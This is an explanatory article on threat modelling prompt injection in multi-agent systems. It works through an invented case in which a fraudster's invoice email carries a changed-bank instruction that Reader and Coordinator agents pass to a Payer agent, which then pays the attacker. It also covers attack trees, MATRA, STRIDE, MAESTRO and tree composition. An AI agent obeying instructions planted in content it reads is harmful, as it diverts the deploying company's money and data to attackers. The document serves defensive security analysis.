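# Threat modelling for prompt injection that passes between tool-using AI agents

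## How an injected instruction moves from one agent to the next

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model. The attacker writes text that reaches the model, and the model follows it as if it came from someone entitled to give instructions. The term dates from 2022. Since then, developers have connected models to mailboxes, databases and payment systems, and have begun to build systems in which several models pass work to each other. In such a system, an injected instruction can enter in one place, such as through an email, and do damage in another. Threat modelling means working out in advance what an attacker could want from a system, how they could get it, and where a defence would stop them.

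### Agents, tools and delegation

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and acts on their results. A tool is a function or service the agent can call, such as reading mail or making a payment. In each turn of the loop, the model writes a structured request for a tool, the surrounding software executes the request, and the result goes into the text the model reads on its next turn (*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, 2026). The loop repeats until the agent meets its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, 2026).

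Whatever a tool returns becomes part of what the model reads, no matter who wrote it. The model does not access the mailbox or the bank account directly. It only writes requests, which the software can block. That software and the protocols that carry messages between agents make up the platform. The platform can restrict each agent to a permission set, which defines the tool calls the agent may make and any limits on their arguments. For example, a permission set might allow payments only below a certain sum. Developers often grant more permissions than the job needs. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) notes that OWASP, which publishes lists of common software security risks, counts this "excessive agency" among the major risks for language-model applications.

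Delegation means that one agent gives another a task. In a typical chain, one agent retrieves material, another analyses it and a third acts on the analysis. Two open standards support these connections: the Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data sources, and the Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to each other. Agents from different companies can use Agent2Agent to find one another, delegate tasks and exchange results (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026).

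### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious instruction into the interface. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes a typical indirect case as involving a user with a legitimate task, an agent working on the user's behalf, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker works through the outside source and need not interact with the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One applicant hides an instruction in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does.

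Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which the attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and a badly written site runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a request is command and which part is data, so that the database engine cannot execute the data. David C warns security staff against expecting a similar remedy for prompt injection. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's email as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. On this view, it may well never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely.

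Developers wrap each stretch of text in a tag that gives its role, such as user or tool output, and train models to give some roles precedence over others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the tag's effect on the activations.

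In a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose internals can be inspected, the probe gave the model's correctly tagged reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, against 3% for the user's text. The figure for the reasoning was still 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. The result therefore depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose with the role confusion the probe measured, from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

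These results slightly qualify David C's account. Models do form some internal estimate of where text comes from, so it is too strong to claim that they draw no distinction at all. However, an attacker fully controls the style of the injected text and can shift the estimate by imitating another style. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. It lists several lines of research that might produce such a boundary, including an external policy engine that decides which content may authorise an action.

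For now, it is prudent in threat modelling to assume, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun do, that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. An analyst can then trace where an attacker's text can travel and what the agents along the way have permission to do, without having to predict whether a particular model will follow a particular text. David C treats the worst case as equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the system's tools.

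### Attack trees

An attack tree, which some writers call a threat tree, is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into sub-goals. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, introduced the idea to working programmers with the example of a safe. Slightly shortened, his tree looks like this:

```
Open the safe  [OR]
├─ Pick the lock
├─ Cut the safe open
├─ Install the safe badly, so that it opens easily later
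└─ Learn the combination  [OR]
   ├─ Find it written down
   └─ Get it from the owner  [OR]
      ├─ Bribe the owner
      └─ Eavesdrop  [AND]
         ├─ Listen to a conversation
         └─ Get the owner to say the combination
```

The goal at the top of the tree is the root, and the leaves are the steps at the bottom that the analyst does not break down any further. The analyst marks each leaf as possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR is possible if any of its branches is, and an AND only if all of them are. Listening in, for example, achieves nothing unless the owner also says the combination aloud. With the values that Schneier made up for his safe, the only possible attacks are cutting it open and bribing the owner.

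A finished tree can also become part of a larger one. Schneier included his tree for PGP, an email encryption program, and the tree for the safe in a larger tree about reading a message that one computer sends to another. Someone who reuses the PGP tree needs to know only the values at its root.

### Three agents that pay invoices

Suppose a company uses three agents to pay its suppliers. Reader opens supplier emails and summarises them. Coordinator reads the summaries and assigns tasks. Payer makes the payments. The company and its figures, including the payment limit in the table below, are invented.

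| Agent | What it reads | Permission set |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Any email that arrives at the invoices address | Open mail; send summaries to Coordinator |
| Coordinator | Reader's summaries | Delegate tasks to Reader and Payer |
| Payer | Coordinator's requests | Make payments of up to €10,000 each, to any account |

The harm to prevent is a payment to an account that the attacker chose.

As a security measure, only Reader handles mail from strangers, and Reader has no payment tool. David C recommends a similar design, citing a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Reader satisfies this rule, under which a model that reads email from strangers should have no access to privileged tools.

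The attacker, posing as a supplier, emails a plausible invoice. It includes a passage saying the supplier has changed banks and directing payment to a new account.

Reader opens the email and writes a summary. It may treat the passage as an instruction and shape the summary as the attacker wishes. But a faithful summary would also help the attacker, since Reader's job is to report what suppliers ask for, and this email asks for payment to a new account. This risk is easy to overlook because Reader has done nothing wrong. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* makes the general point that an agent may forward forged claims of authority to downstream agents even when its own system prompt is intact.

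Coordinator then reads the summary, which comes from another of the company's own agents and may not show that the account number came from a stranger. Security analysts draw a line called a trust boundary wherever data passes between parts of a system that they trust differently. A diagram of the invoice system would surely have one between the inbox and Reader, but an analyst might well omit the one between Reader and Coordinator because the company runs both.

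*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) treats injection that passes between agents as a separate category from direct injection and injection through tool outputs. Its threat model assumes an attacker who controls content that at least one agent processes but does not control any of the agents. Some of the techniques it catalogues are elaborate. One makes an agent's message resemble system-level text so that the receiving agent gives it more weight, and another causes an agent to request subtasks from agents outside the intended delegation path. The invoice attack needs neither, because Coordinator's job is to turn invoices into payment requests. It therefore instructs Payer to pay this one into the new account.

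Payer receives the request, finds the amount under €10,000 and calls the payment tool. Payer is traditionally called a confused deputy, a component that holds a privilege the attacker lacks and exercises it on the attacker's behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and the description suits Reader and Coordinator well. Payer's case is somewhat different. Distinguishing instructions from data more reliably would not have prevented the payment, even if Payer had honoured every role tag perfectly, because Coordinator's request really is an instruction and arrived through the proper channel.

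### Where Payer's tree stops

An analyst who wants to model this attack might reasonably begin with the agent that moves the money. The attack tree for a single agent or tool is a component tree, and the harmful event at its root is that component's top threat. In its simplest form, Payer's tree has two leaves:

```
Payer pays an account the attacker chose  [AND]
├─ Coordinator sends a payment request the attacker chose
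└─ Payer carries out the request
```

The analyst can examine the leaf "Payer carries out the request" by looking at Payer and its permission set. The other leaf, in which Coordinator sends a payment request that the attacker chose, lies outside Payer. Its causes depend on what Coordinator reads and is permitted to do, and the people who built Payer may know little about either, since another team or company may have built Coordinator. Payer's tree therefore ends at that event. The same event is the top threat in Coordinator's tree, which covers its causes but ends at a summary from Reader. An analyst could draw all three trees correctly and still have no diagram that shows the whole route from the stranger's email to the payment.

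## Drawing an attack tree for each agent and tool by hand

An analyst who draws attack trees by hand starts with the whole system and works down to its parts. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) adapts a risk-assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology into one such procedure for systems built on language models. The procedure has four stages: system analysis, impact assessment, attack tree construction and risk quantification. The paper demonstrates it on a single assistant with many tools and notes that systems of several agents may need extensions to the method. The four stages still give a workable order for the invoice system, provided that the analyst finishes by drawing a separate tree for each agent.

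### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

In the first stage, the analyst collects architecture documents, source code and configuration files. From these they draw a data-flow diagram, which shows the processes that handle data, the stores that hold it, the outsiders who send or receive it, and the trust boundaries it crosses. The analyst also lists the assets, the resources that need protection. In the invoice system, the main asset is the money in the company's bank account. The mailbox and the suppliers' bank details are also assets.

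The table below lists the flows in the invented invoice system. Its last column has no equivalent in a standard data-flow diagram, but it helps in deciding where the trust boundaries go.

| From | To | What passes | Whose words it may contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Inbox | Email | Anyone's |
| Inbox | Reader | Email | Anyone's |
| Reader | Coordinator | Summary | Reader's and the email sender's |
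| Coordinator | Reader | Task | Coordinator's, plus anything it took from earlier summaries |
| Coordinator | Payer | Payment request | Coordinator's and the email sender's |
| Payer | Payment tool | Payment call | Payer's, with an account number that may be the sender's |
| Payment tool | Payer | Result | The tool's and perhaps the account holder's |
| Payer | Coordinator | Report on the payment | Payer's, plus anything it took from the result |

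A trust boundary belongs on every row whose last column includes someone with no right to give the receiver orders. By this test, there is one between Reader and Coordinator. Drawing on his own security reviews, Schneider (2026) similarly advises analysts in *Threat modeling agentic AI* to list every channel through which an attacker could introduce content, including tool responses, retrieved documents and messages between agents.

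### Choosing the top threats

In the second stage, the analyst decides which harms deserve a tree. The analyst first selects threat sources, the people or conditions that could cause harm, and drops any that lack a credible motive or a realistic way in. For the invoice system, a fraudster posing as a supplier stays on the list. Accident also stays, because Van hamme and colleagues would always include it where a system executes tools autonomously.

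The analyst then asks the people responsible for the business what would happen if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. They grade the impact as low, moderate or high. High means major disruption or significant losses, and slow or perhaps impossible recovery. Each serious answer becomes an impact scenario, which names the asset, the property lost and the concrete harm.

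In one scenario for the invoice system, the company's money goes to an account the attacker chose. Payer cannot send more than €10,000 at a time, but its permission set does not limit the number of payments, so a high grade is safer than a moderate one.

Starting from harms keeps the number of trees manageable. The drawback is that a harm nobody mentions in this conversation never gets a tree.

### Breaking a threat down

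A MATRA tree has four levels. The impact scenario is the root. Below it are the attacker's objectives, all of which must succeed. Each objective has one or more techniques, such as indirect prompt injection, and each technique has vectors, which are the concrete ways of using it in this particular system. The invoice scenario might look like this:

```
Impact: company money goes to an account the attacker chose  [AND]
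├─ Objective: manipulate the agents
│  └─ Technique: indirect prompt injection  [OR]
│     ├─ Vector: text in the body of an invoice email
│     └─ Vector: hidden text in an attached PDF
└─ Objective: make an unauthorised payment
   └─ Technique: misuse of a permitted tool
      └─ Vector: Payer's call to the payment tool
```

The analyst fills in the levels from the top down. To find techniques, they consult the data-flow diagram and published catalogues of attacks on language models, such as OWASP's and MITRE's, and note which controls already exist. They then look for places in the diagram where each technique could work, and leave out any vector the architecture does not allow.

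### Rating the tree

In the fourth stage the analyst rates every vector in two steps. The first compares the attacker's capability with the skill that the vector requires, and gives a grade called capability fit:

| Attacker's capability | Low skill required | Moderate skill required | High skill required |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |

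The second step estimates how likely the vector is to succeed against the existing controls. Van hamme and colleagues call this the residual success likelihood, and combine it with capability fit as follows:

| Capability fit | Low residual likelihood | Moderate residual likelihood | High residual likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
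| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |

An accident has no attacker whose capability can be graded, so the analyst instead estimates how likely the error is to occur on its own.

The analyst then carries the ratings up the tree. Each objective takes the highest rating among its vectors, since an attacker will choose the easiest route. The whole scenario takes the lowest rating among its objectives, since all of them must succeed. This is Schneier's rule for possible and impossible steps, extended from two grades to three. Finally, the analyst counts low, moderate and high as 1, 2 and 3 and multiplies likelihood by impact. The result runs from 1 (very low risk) to 9 (very high risk).

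Suppose the fraudster has low capability. Writing a plausible invoice takes little skill and no control blocks it, so the likelihood of that vector is high. Hiding text in a PDF takes moderate skill, and if the mail tool strips hidden text, the likelihood of that vector is low. The first objective takes the higher of the two ratings, which is high. The payment also rates high, because the tool will pay any account. The scenario's likelihood is therefore high. Its impact is also high, so its risk is 9.

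If the company restricts Payer to a list of approved accounts that no agent can edit, the residual likelihood of the payment vector falls to low, its combined rating falls to moderate, and the scenario's risk falls to 6. Better filtering of PDFs would not have changed the scenario's risk, because the email body would still have set the rating for the first objective. A tree makes such comparisons easy, although all the grades in it are expert judgements. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest-of-the-highest rule may also underestimate risk where several moderate paths interact, so they recommend that analysts also look at the full set of feasible vectors.

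### The three component trees

The tree above treats Reader, Coordinator and Payer as one thing to be manipulated. It contains no trace of the route from one agent to the next, and its first objective leaves out the case in which Reader summarises the email faithfully. For a system of several agents, it is better to repeat the third stage once for each component:

```
PAYER
Payer pays an account the attacker chose  [AND]
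├─ Coordinator sends a payment request the attacker chose
└─ Payer carries out the request

COORDINATOR
Coordinator sends a payment request the attacker chose  [AND]
├─ Reader sends a summary containing the attacker's instruction
└─ Coordinator treats the instruction as a task

READER
Reader sends a summary containing the attacker's instruction  [AND]
├─ Reader opens the attacker's email
└─ Reader copies the instruction into its summary
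```

Only Payer's top threat is a harm to the business. A tainted summary costs the company nothing unless another agent acts on it, so an analyst who looked only for financial harm would probably not draw a tree for Reader. For an agent without dangerous tools, the top threats are the messages it can send to other agents, and the data-flow table lists these messages.

Each of the three trees has one leaf for something reaching the agent and another for the agent acting on it. A company can defend against the first by controlling what reaches the agent or labelling where the content came from, and against the second by changing what the agent does with such content or what it has permission to do. The leaf "Coordinator treats the instruction as a task" describes Coordinator's ordinary work, so the analyst should rate it as likely even if the model resists every known injection.

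The leaves also need careful wording. Here, the first leaf of Payer's tree matches the root of Coordinator's tree word for word. If one team had written "malicious request" and another "wrong task assigned", a reader might not notice that both phrases refer to the same event.

An analyst can stop breaking down a step when its causes lie in another component, or when they can name a control that would block it and someone who can check that control. The leaf "Reader opens the attacker's email" meets the second condition because the mailbox's administrator can check which senders get through.

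A tool needs its own tree if it can do harm without any mistake by the agent. The mail tool, for example, could alter an email before Reader sees it or send a copy elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes how the publisher of postmark-mcp, a Model Context Protocol server, released fifteen clean versions before adding a line that leaked data. Such an event belongs in the mail tool's tree rather than Reader's. The root of the mail tool's tree could be "the mail tool gives Reader text that the sender did not write".

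### STRIDE and MAESTRO on the same diagram

Two other methods can help an analyst find threats they would not have thought of. STRIDE, developed by Microsoft, sorts threats into six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compares the two main ways of using it. In the per-element variant, analysts check each part of the data-flow diagram, using a chart that shows which categories apply to each type of part. In the per-interaction variant, they check the exchanges between parts.

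STRIDE works well for questions such as whether an outsider could pose as Reader or change a payment request in transit, but less well for the invoice attack. Reader really did send the summary and nobody altered it on the way, so there is no spoofing or tampering between the agents. Schneider makes the same point about an email assistant whose mailbox, document retrieval, model and tools each pass a separate STRIDE review. An attacker's email could still lead the assistant to leak data, as in the EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot.

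Schneider adds that analysts can find the attack with STRIDE if they apply it to the whole attack path. A stranger who cannot make payments gets one made through the three invoice agents, which is clearly an elevation of privilege. The weakness therefore lies partly in how analysts use the method. With the per-interaction variant, they do examine the message between Reader and Coordinator, but they still look at one exchange at a time.

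MAESTRO is a newer method designed for AI agents. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published it through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The analyst divides the system into seven layers:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other applications

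Each layer comes with a list of typical threats. After going through the lists, the analyst looks for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and uses that access to plant false data in an agent's data store, which corrupts the model's next update. The remaining steps are to assess the risks, plan and implement defences, and monitor the system.

For the invoice system, MAESTRO would add threats that the component trees omit, such as a compromised software library, falsified logs or a fake agent in the registry that other agents consult. It is weaker on honest agents that pass on bad content. For systems of several agents, Huang lists message interception and impersonation, and recommends secure protocols, mutual authentication and input validation. Authentication would not stop the invoice attack, because the summary really does come from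 Reader. Huang also describes an attacker who takes over a higher-level agent to control its subordinates, but in the invoice attack the influence runs upwards from Reader to Coordinator. The nearest entry is the "goal misalignment cascade", in which one agent's corrupted goal spreads to others. It does not quite fit, since Reader's goal can remain what the company intended.

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that practitioners choose a method that suits their organisation, and describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE. It adds its own list of 17 threats, three of which directly concern communication between agents: poisoned communication, attacks that exploit delegation and trust between agents, and abuse of protocols such as Agent2Agent. The entry on delegation and trust describes the invoice attack well. An analyst using this list would probably identify the right threat,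 but would still need a tree to see the attack's steps and which of them a given control blocks.

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) applies OWASP's threat list to systems of several agents. In November 2026, OWASP released *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide for developers and defenders that covers secure architecture, access controls, runtime protection and testing. The release page does not mention the 2025 guide or announce any change to its method, and OWASP still listed that guide as version 1.0 later that month. Analysts can reasonably keep using the 2025 guide for threat modelling and use the newer one for defences.

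### Mistakes that show in the drawing

A leaf that says only "prompt injection" is a common sign of unfinished work. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of top risks for agentic applications, according to Help Net Security, so the term does little to narrow down what happens. Schneider argues that an analyst must break it down into the different ways an injection can spread through planning, tool selection, memory and messages between agents. For Reader, the breakdown could begin like this:

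```
Reader copies the instruction into its summary  [OR]
├─ Reader obeys text addressed to it and shapes the summary accordingly
└─ Reader accurately reports that the supplier wants payment to a new account
```

A filter that detects commands aimed at a model might block the first branch. It would probably miss the second, because the email in that branch contains only a business request. If the tree had just one leaf labelled "prompt injection", the analyst could mark the whole problem as solved once the filter was in place.

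Many diagrams also lack return channels, showing a task or tool call with no arrow for the reply. In the invoice system, the payment tool may return the account holder's name, which a fraudster can partly choose when opening an account. Payer reads the result and reports to Coordinator, which can delegate further tasks. A diagram that ends at the payment tool therefore omits a second way for the attacker's text to enter the system.

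Shared memory is easy to overlook because it carries information between agents without either sending the other a message. Suppose the company adds a supplier file, which Reader updates when a supplier's details change and Payer checks before each payment. The attacker's account number can then reach Payer without passing through Coordinator, and it may stay in the file for weeks before a payment uses it. OWASP describes a similar case in which an attacker plants false refund policies in memory that several customer-service agents share. *Threat Taxonomy*, part of an independent playbook based on MAESTRO, also describes an agent that stores a malicious peer's message in its own memory, and treats this as a gap in OWASP's core list. The analyst can catch such omissions by checking whether any agent uses information that no arrow in the diagram delivers to it.

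A threat model will miss accidental harm if every root mentions an attacker. Van hamme and colleagues cover such harm with a parallel tree that replaces manipulation with unexpected behaviour by the language model. In one of their scenarios, a faulty database command cancels bookings that customers have already paid for. In the invoice system, Reader might misread a digit in a genuine account number, and Payer might then send the money to a stranger. The root "Payer pays an account the attacker chose" excludes this event, so Payer needs a second tree with the root "Payer pays the wrong account by mistake". Drawing both trees also helps in choosing defences. The list of approved accounts would stop most payments of either kind, while a filter for injected instructions would not catch the misread digit.

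### How well people do this by hand

How complete an attack tree is depends on what the analyst knows and which catalogues they consult, as Van hamme and colleagues say of their own method. The available experiments mostly concern STRIDE and conventional software, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, compared a team using STRIDE with a team using eSTRIDE, a variant that steers analysts towards fewer threats. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. The researchers found no incorrect threats in either set, but judged that 15 of the STRIDE team's lacked sufficient information because the team had not identified an attack scenario or a vulnerability. In one case, the team agreed that an attacker could hack a phone but did not discuss how. An attack tree leaf labelled only "prompt injection"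 has the same fault. That left the STRIDE team with 12 adequately described threats, against the eSTRIDE team's 13. Because only one team used each method, the results could reflect the teams' skill as well as the method.

The replication experiment on the two STRIDE variants measured precision (the share of reported threats that are genuine) but not recall (the share of genuine threats that participants found), so it provides no evidence on completeness. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), which reviews this line of research, reports no significant difference between the variants in precision or productivity. It also describes drawing a data-flow diagram as challenging, and participants in its own experiment received a finished one.

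That difficulty matters a good deal for agent systems, because if the diagram leaves out a reply or shared file, so will every tree drawn from it. None of these studies measured how often analysts make such errors with agents. A company can get a rough idea for its own system by having two analysts draw the diagram and trees separately from the same documents, then counting the flows and leaves that only one of them found.

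## Joining the trees where one component's leaf is another's threat

Coordinator's tree and Payer's tree each have a leaf that is also the top threat of another agent's tree. The analyst connects the trees at these points, called joins, to get a joined tree that runs from the stranger's email to the payment. Deciding whether a join is correct takes longer than drawing it, because two events can share a description without being the same event.

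### Components with inputs and outputs

Schneier could put his PGP tree inside a larger tree because the PGP tree was finished. Coordinator's tree is not, so a theory of joining has to define an unfinished tree. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, provide such a definition. Their "attack tree component" is a graph of AND gates, OR gates, leaves and inputs. An input is an empty place for another component to fill. The component also has a list of outputs, the events that it offers to other components. Each gate points to its children, and no chain of children may lead back to its starting point. (Agents that message each other in a circle break this last rule, and the next section deals with them.)

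In an agent's tree, the output is normally the top threat, and the inputs are the leaves with causes in other components. An input here is an event, such as Reader sending a summary that contains the attacker's instruction, not the data that the agent reads. The other leaves, such as "Payer carries out the request", remain ordinary leaves.

A component with i inputs and j outputs has the type i → j. A complete attack tree has no inputs and one output, so its type is 0 → 1. The three trees for the invented invoice system have these types:

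| Tree | Input | Output | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | None | Reader sends a summary containing the attacker's instruction | 0 → 1 |
| Coordinator | Reader sends a summary containing the attacker's instruction | Coordinator sends a payment request the attacker chose | 1 → 1 |
| Payer | Coordinator sends a payment request the attacker chose | Payer pays an account the attacker chose | 1 → 1 |

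An analyst can combine components in two ways. One is sequential composition, which connects them end to end. To form T ∘ S, the analyst merges each output of S with the input of T in the same position, so S must have as many outputs as T has inputs. The notation reads from right to left, so S is the component nearer the leaves.

Parallel composition, written S ⊗ T, places two components side by side without connecting them. The result has the inputs and outputs of both.

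Some attacks also need a copy operation, which passes one event to two places. In Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's example, an intruder has to get through a turnstile and then an office door, and a single forged badge opens both. If the analyst drew the badge as two leaves, a reader could think the intruder must forge two badges. The other wiring pieces are a plain wire, which passes an event on unchanged; a swap, which reverses the order of two events; and a delete, which drops an unused output.

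An analyst can build every component from single gates, single leaves and these wiring pieces by laying them side by side in layers and connecting each layer to the next. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg take this theorem from a 1999 paper by Andrea Corradini and Fabio Gadducci. There is usually more than one way to build the same component. The theorem keeps rules for assessing trees short, because once an analyst has decided what each gate, leaf and wiring piece does to a value, the value of every larger tree follows.

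### Joining the three invoice trees

It helps to give each of the four ordinary leaves a letter:

- e: Reader opens the attacker's email
- c: Reader copies the instruction into its summary
- t: Coordinator treats the instruction as a task
- p: Payer carries out the request

The three trees then look like this as formulas, where "wire" marks an open input:

```
Reader      = AND ∘ (e ⊗ c)
Coordinator = AND ∘ (wire ⊗ t)
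Payer       = AND ∘ (wire ⊗ p)
```

The analyst can start by joining Reader to Coordinator. Reader's output fills Coordinator's input, and the result, Coordinator ∘ Reader, has no inputs left:

```
Coordinator sends a payment request the attacker chose  [AND]
├─ Reader sends a summary containing the attacker's instruction  [AND]  ← join
│  ├─ Reader opens the attacker's email
│  └─ Reader copies the instruction into its summary
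└─ Coordinator treats the instruction as a task
```

The output of this larger tree fills Payer's input in turn. The complete formula is Payer ∘ Coordinator ∘ Reader, and the joined tree is:

```
Payer pays an account the attacker chose  [AND]
├─ Coordinator sends a payment request the attacker chose  [AND]  ← join
│  ├─ Reader sends a summary containing the attacker's instruction  [AND]  ← join
│  │  ├─ Reader opens the attacker's email
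│  │  └─ Reader copies the instruction into its summary
│  └─ Coordinator treats the instruction as a task
└─ Payer carries out the request
```

Joining Payer to Coordinator first and adding Reader afterwards gives the same tree, so the teams do not have to agree on an order. The result has type 0 → 1, which means the route has no gaps. All the gates are ANDs, so blocking any one of the four leaves stops this attack. Payer's developers, who could previously work only on the last leaf, can now consider whether changing Reader or Coordinator would take less work.

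A component with open inputs also has a logical function. For example, Coordinator's top threat is possible if its input and t are both possible. A company that buys Coordinator from a supplier could therefore join its tree to other trees without seeing inside it, if the supplier discloses this function and describes the input precisely.

Joining keeps leaves separate even if they have the same name. If Reader's tree and Payer's tree both contained the leaf "the attacker steals the administrator's password", the joined tree would contain it twice. To show that a single theft contributes to both branches, the analyst has to replace the leaf in each tree with an input and supply both inputs through a copy.

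A leaf can also serve two branches within one component. Suppose that Payer pays only if the account number in a request matches the one in the supplier file from the previous section, which Reader updates. Payer's tree now has two inputs, a request naming the attacker's account and a file entry naming the same account. Reader's tree has two outputs:

```
Output 1: Reader sends a summary naming the attacker's account  [AND]
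├─ Reader opens the attacker's email  (shared leaf)
└─ Reader copies the account number into its summary

Output 2: Reader puts the attacker's account in the supplier file  [AND]
├─ Reader opens the attacker's email  (shared leaf)
└─ Reader updates the supplier's entry
```

If c now stands for copying the account number and u for updating the entry, the formulas become:

```
Reader = (AND ⊗ AND) ∘ (c ⊗ copy ⊗ u) ∘ e
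Payer  = AND ∘ (wire ⊗ wire ⊗ p)
Joined = Payer ∘ (Coordinator ⊗ wire) ∘ Reader
```

In the last line, the summary goes through Coordinator, while the plain wire takes the file entry straight to Payer. The joined tree is no longer strictly a tree, because the email is a leaf with two parents. This shared leaf also exposes a weakness in the new check, since one email can carry out both of the deceptions that the check seems to require. An analyst who drew the email as two leaves could easily miss this, and might also get the attack's cost and probability wrong.

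In *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013) surveyed more than 30 methods based on graphs without loops. They consider it a major advantage that different experts can work on parts of the same model in parallel. Their glossary shows that authors in this field have called the root a top event, a main goal, a main consequence, a main objective and a main action, so the wording of roots and leaves needs care.

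### Earlier uses in safety engineering and cars

Safety engineers had the same problem with fault trees, which resemble attack trees but have a failure at the root and faults or other basic events at the leaves. In *A New Component Concept for Fault Trees*, Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mackel (2004) gave each technical component its own tree with input and output ports. Engineers connect the ports to model the whole system. Kaiser and colleagues say that engineers can develop the components independently and keep them in libraries for reuse. Each component fault tree is a logical function from its input ports and internal events to its output ports, much like the function for Coordinator above.

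Kaiser and colleagues, who invented component fault trees, report that their case studies gave the same results as traditional fault tree analysis, with clearer models. The claim about clarity is their own, but the method has lasted. Steiner (2016) used it to bring security into safety analysis in *Integrating Security Concerns into Safety Analysis of Embedded Systems*, and Ansys' software manual *Component Fault Trees (CFT)* explains how to draw the trees from failure input and output events. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg treat fault trees as a special case of their theory, with nature as the attacker.

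The closest precedent for agents comes from connected cars. Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues (2022), in *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles*, objected that threat modelling in the car industry produced lists of isolated threats and ignored the paths between them. In their method, the analyst lists the weaknesses of each part of the car. Next to each weakness, they write the entry point that it requires, meaning what the attacker must already control. Their small worked example has a control unit connected to a WiFi access point, a Lidar sensor, which measures distance with a laser, and a GPS receiver:

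| Part | Weakness | Entry point required |
|---|---|---|
| WiFi | No access control | None |
| WiFi | Short passphrase | None |
| WiFi | Third-party software without remote updates | None |
| Lidar | No backup sensor | None |
| GPS | No authentication or integrity protection | None |
| Control unit | No authentication or integrity protection for commands | WiFi |
| Control unit | No checks on sensor readings | A sensor |

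The analyst draws a tree for each part of the car and picks the most important assets, here the control unit. They then replace each entry point in the control unit's tree with that entry point's own tree. The merged tree contains five attack paths, three through the WiFi and two through the sensors. In one, the attacker joins an open WiFi network, sends braking commands that the control unit does not authenticate, and causes a rear-end collision. Ebrahimi and colleagues rate this path as moderately feasible and its impact as major. The software tool ThreatGet searches a diagram of the car for such paths.

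They also applied the method to SPIDER, a robot vehicle for testing self-driving software. SPIDER has a gateway between its wireless connections and its internal network. An attacker has to control the WiFi or the radio link to other vehicles before attacking the gateway, so both are listed as entry points for the gateway's weaknesses. Paths through the gateway therefore have an extra join, and each join can multiply the number of paths. Three agents in a row with three alternative weaknesses each would give 27 paths, although the formula for the joined tree would still have only three terms.

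The merging step matches trees by the name of the entry point. The control unit's tree requires "a sensor", and both the Lidar and the GPS qualify, although spoofing the Lidar falsifies distances and spoofing the GPS falsifies the car's position. An attack on the brakes might work with only one of these. ThreatGet checks that data can flow from one part to the other, but the analyst has to decide whether the attacker controls the right data.

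This gap matters more for agents. An attacker who has taken over a WiFi network can usually send anything through it, but an attacker who has influenced Reader controls only what ends up in the summary.

### What the upstream threat has to deliver

In Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's definition, the rule for sequential composition pairs outputs with inputs by their position in the list, regardless of what the events mean. Gates and leaves have labels, but inputs have none. An analyst could therefore connect Reader's summary to an input meant for a stolen password without breaking any rule of the theory.

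A join is valid only if the upstream threat produces everything the downstream leaf requires. For a message between agents, the analyst needs to check the sender, the channel, the authority of the message, and how far the attacker controls its content.

Payer's leaf requires a request from Coordinator. If Payer accepts requests only from Coordinator, then "Reader sends Payer a payment request" does not join to that leaf, however convincing the request is. The message also has to arrive somewhere the next agent will read it. Coordinator might record a suspicious invoice, including the attacker's account number, in an audit log, but this would not help the attacker if Payer never reads the log.

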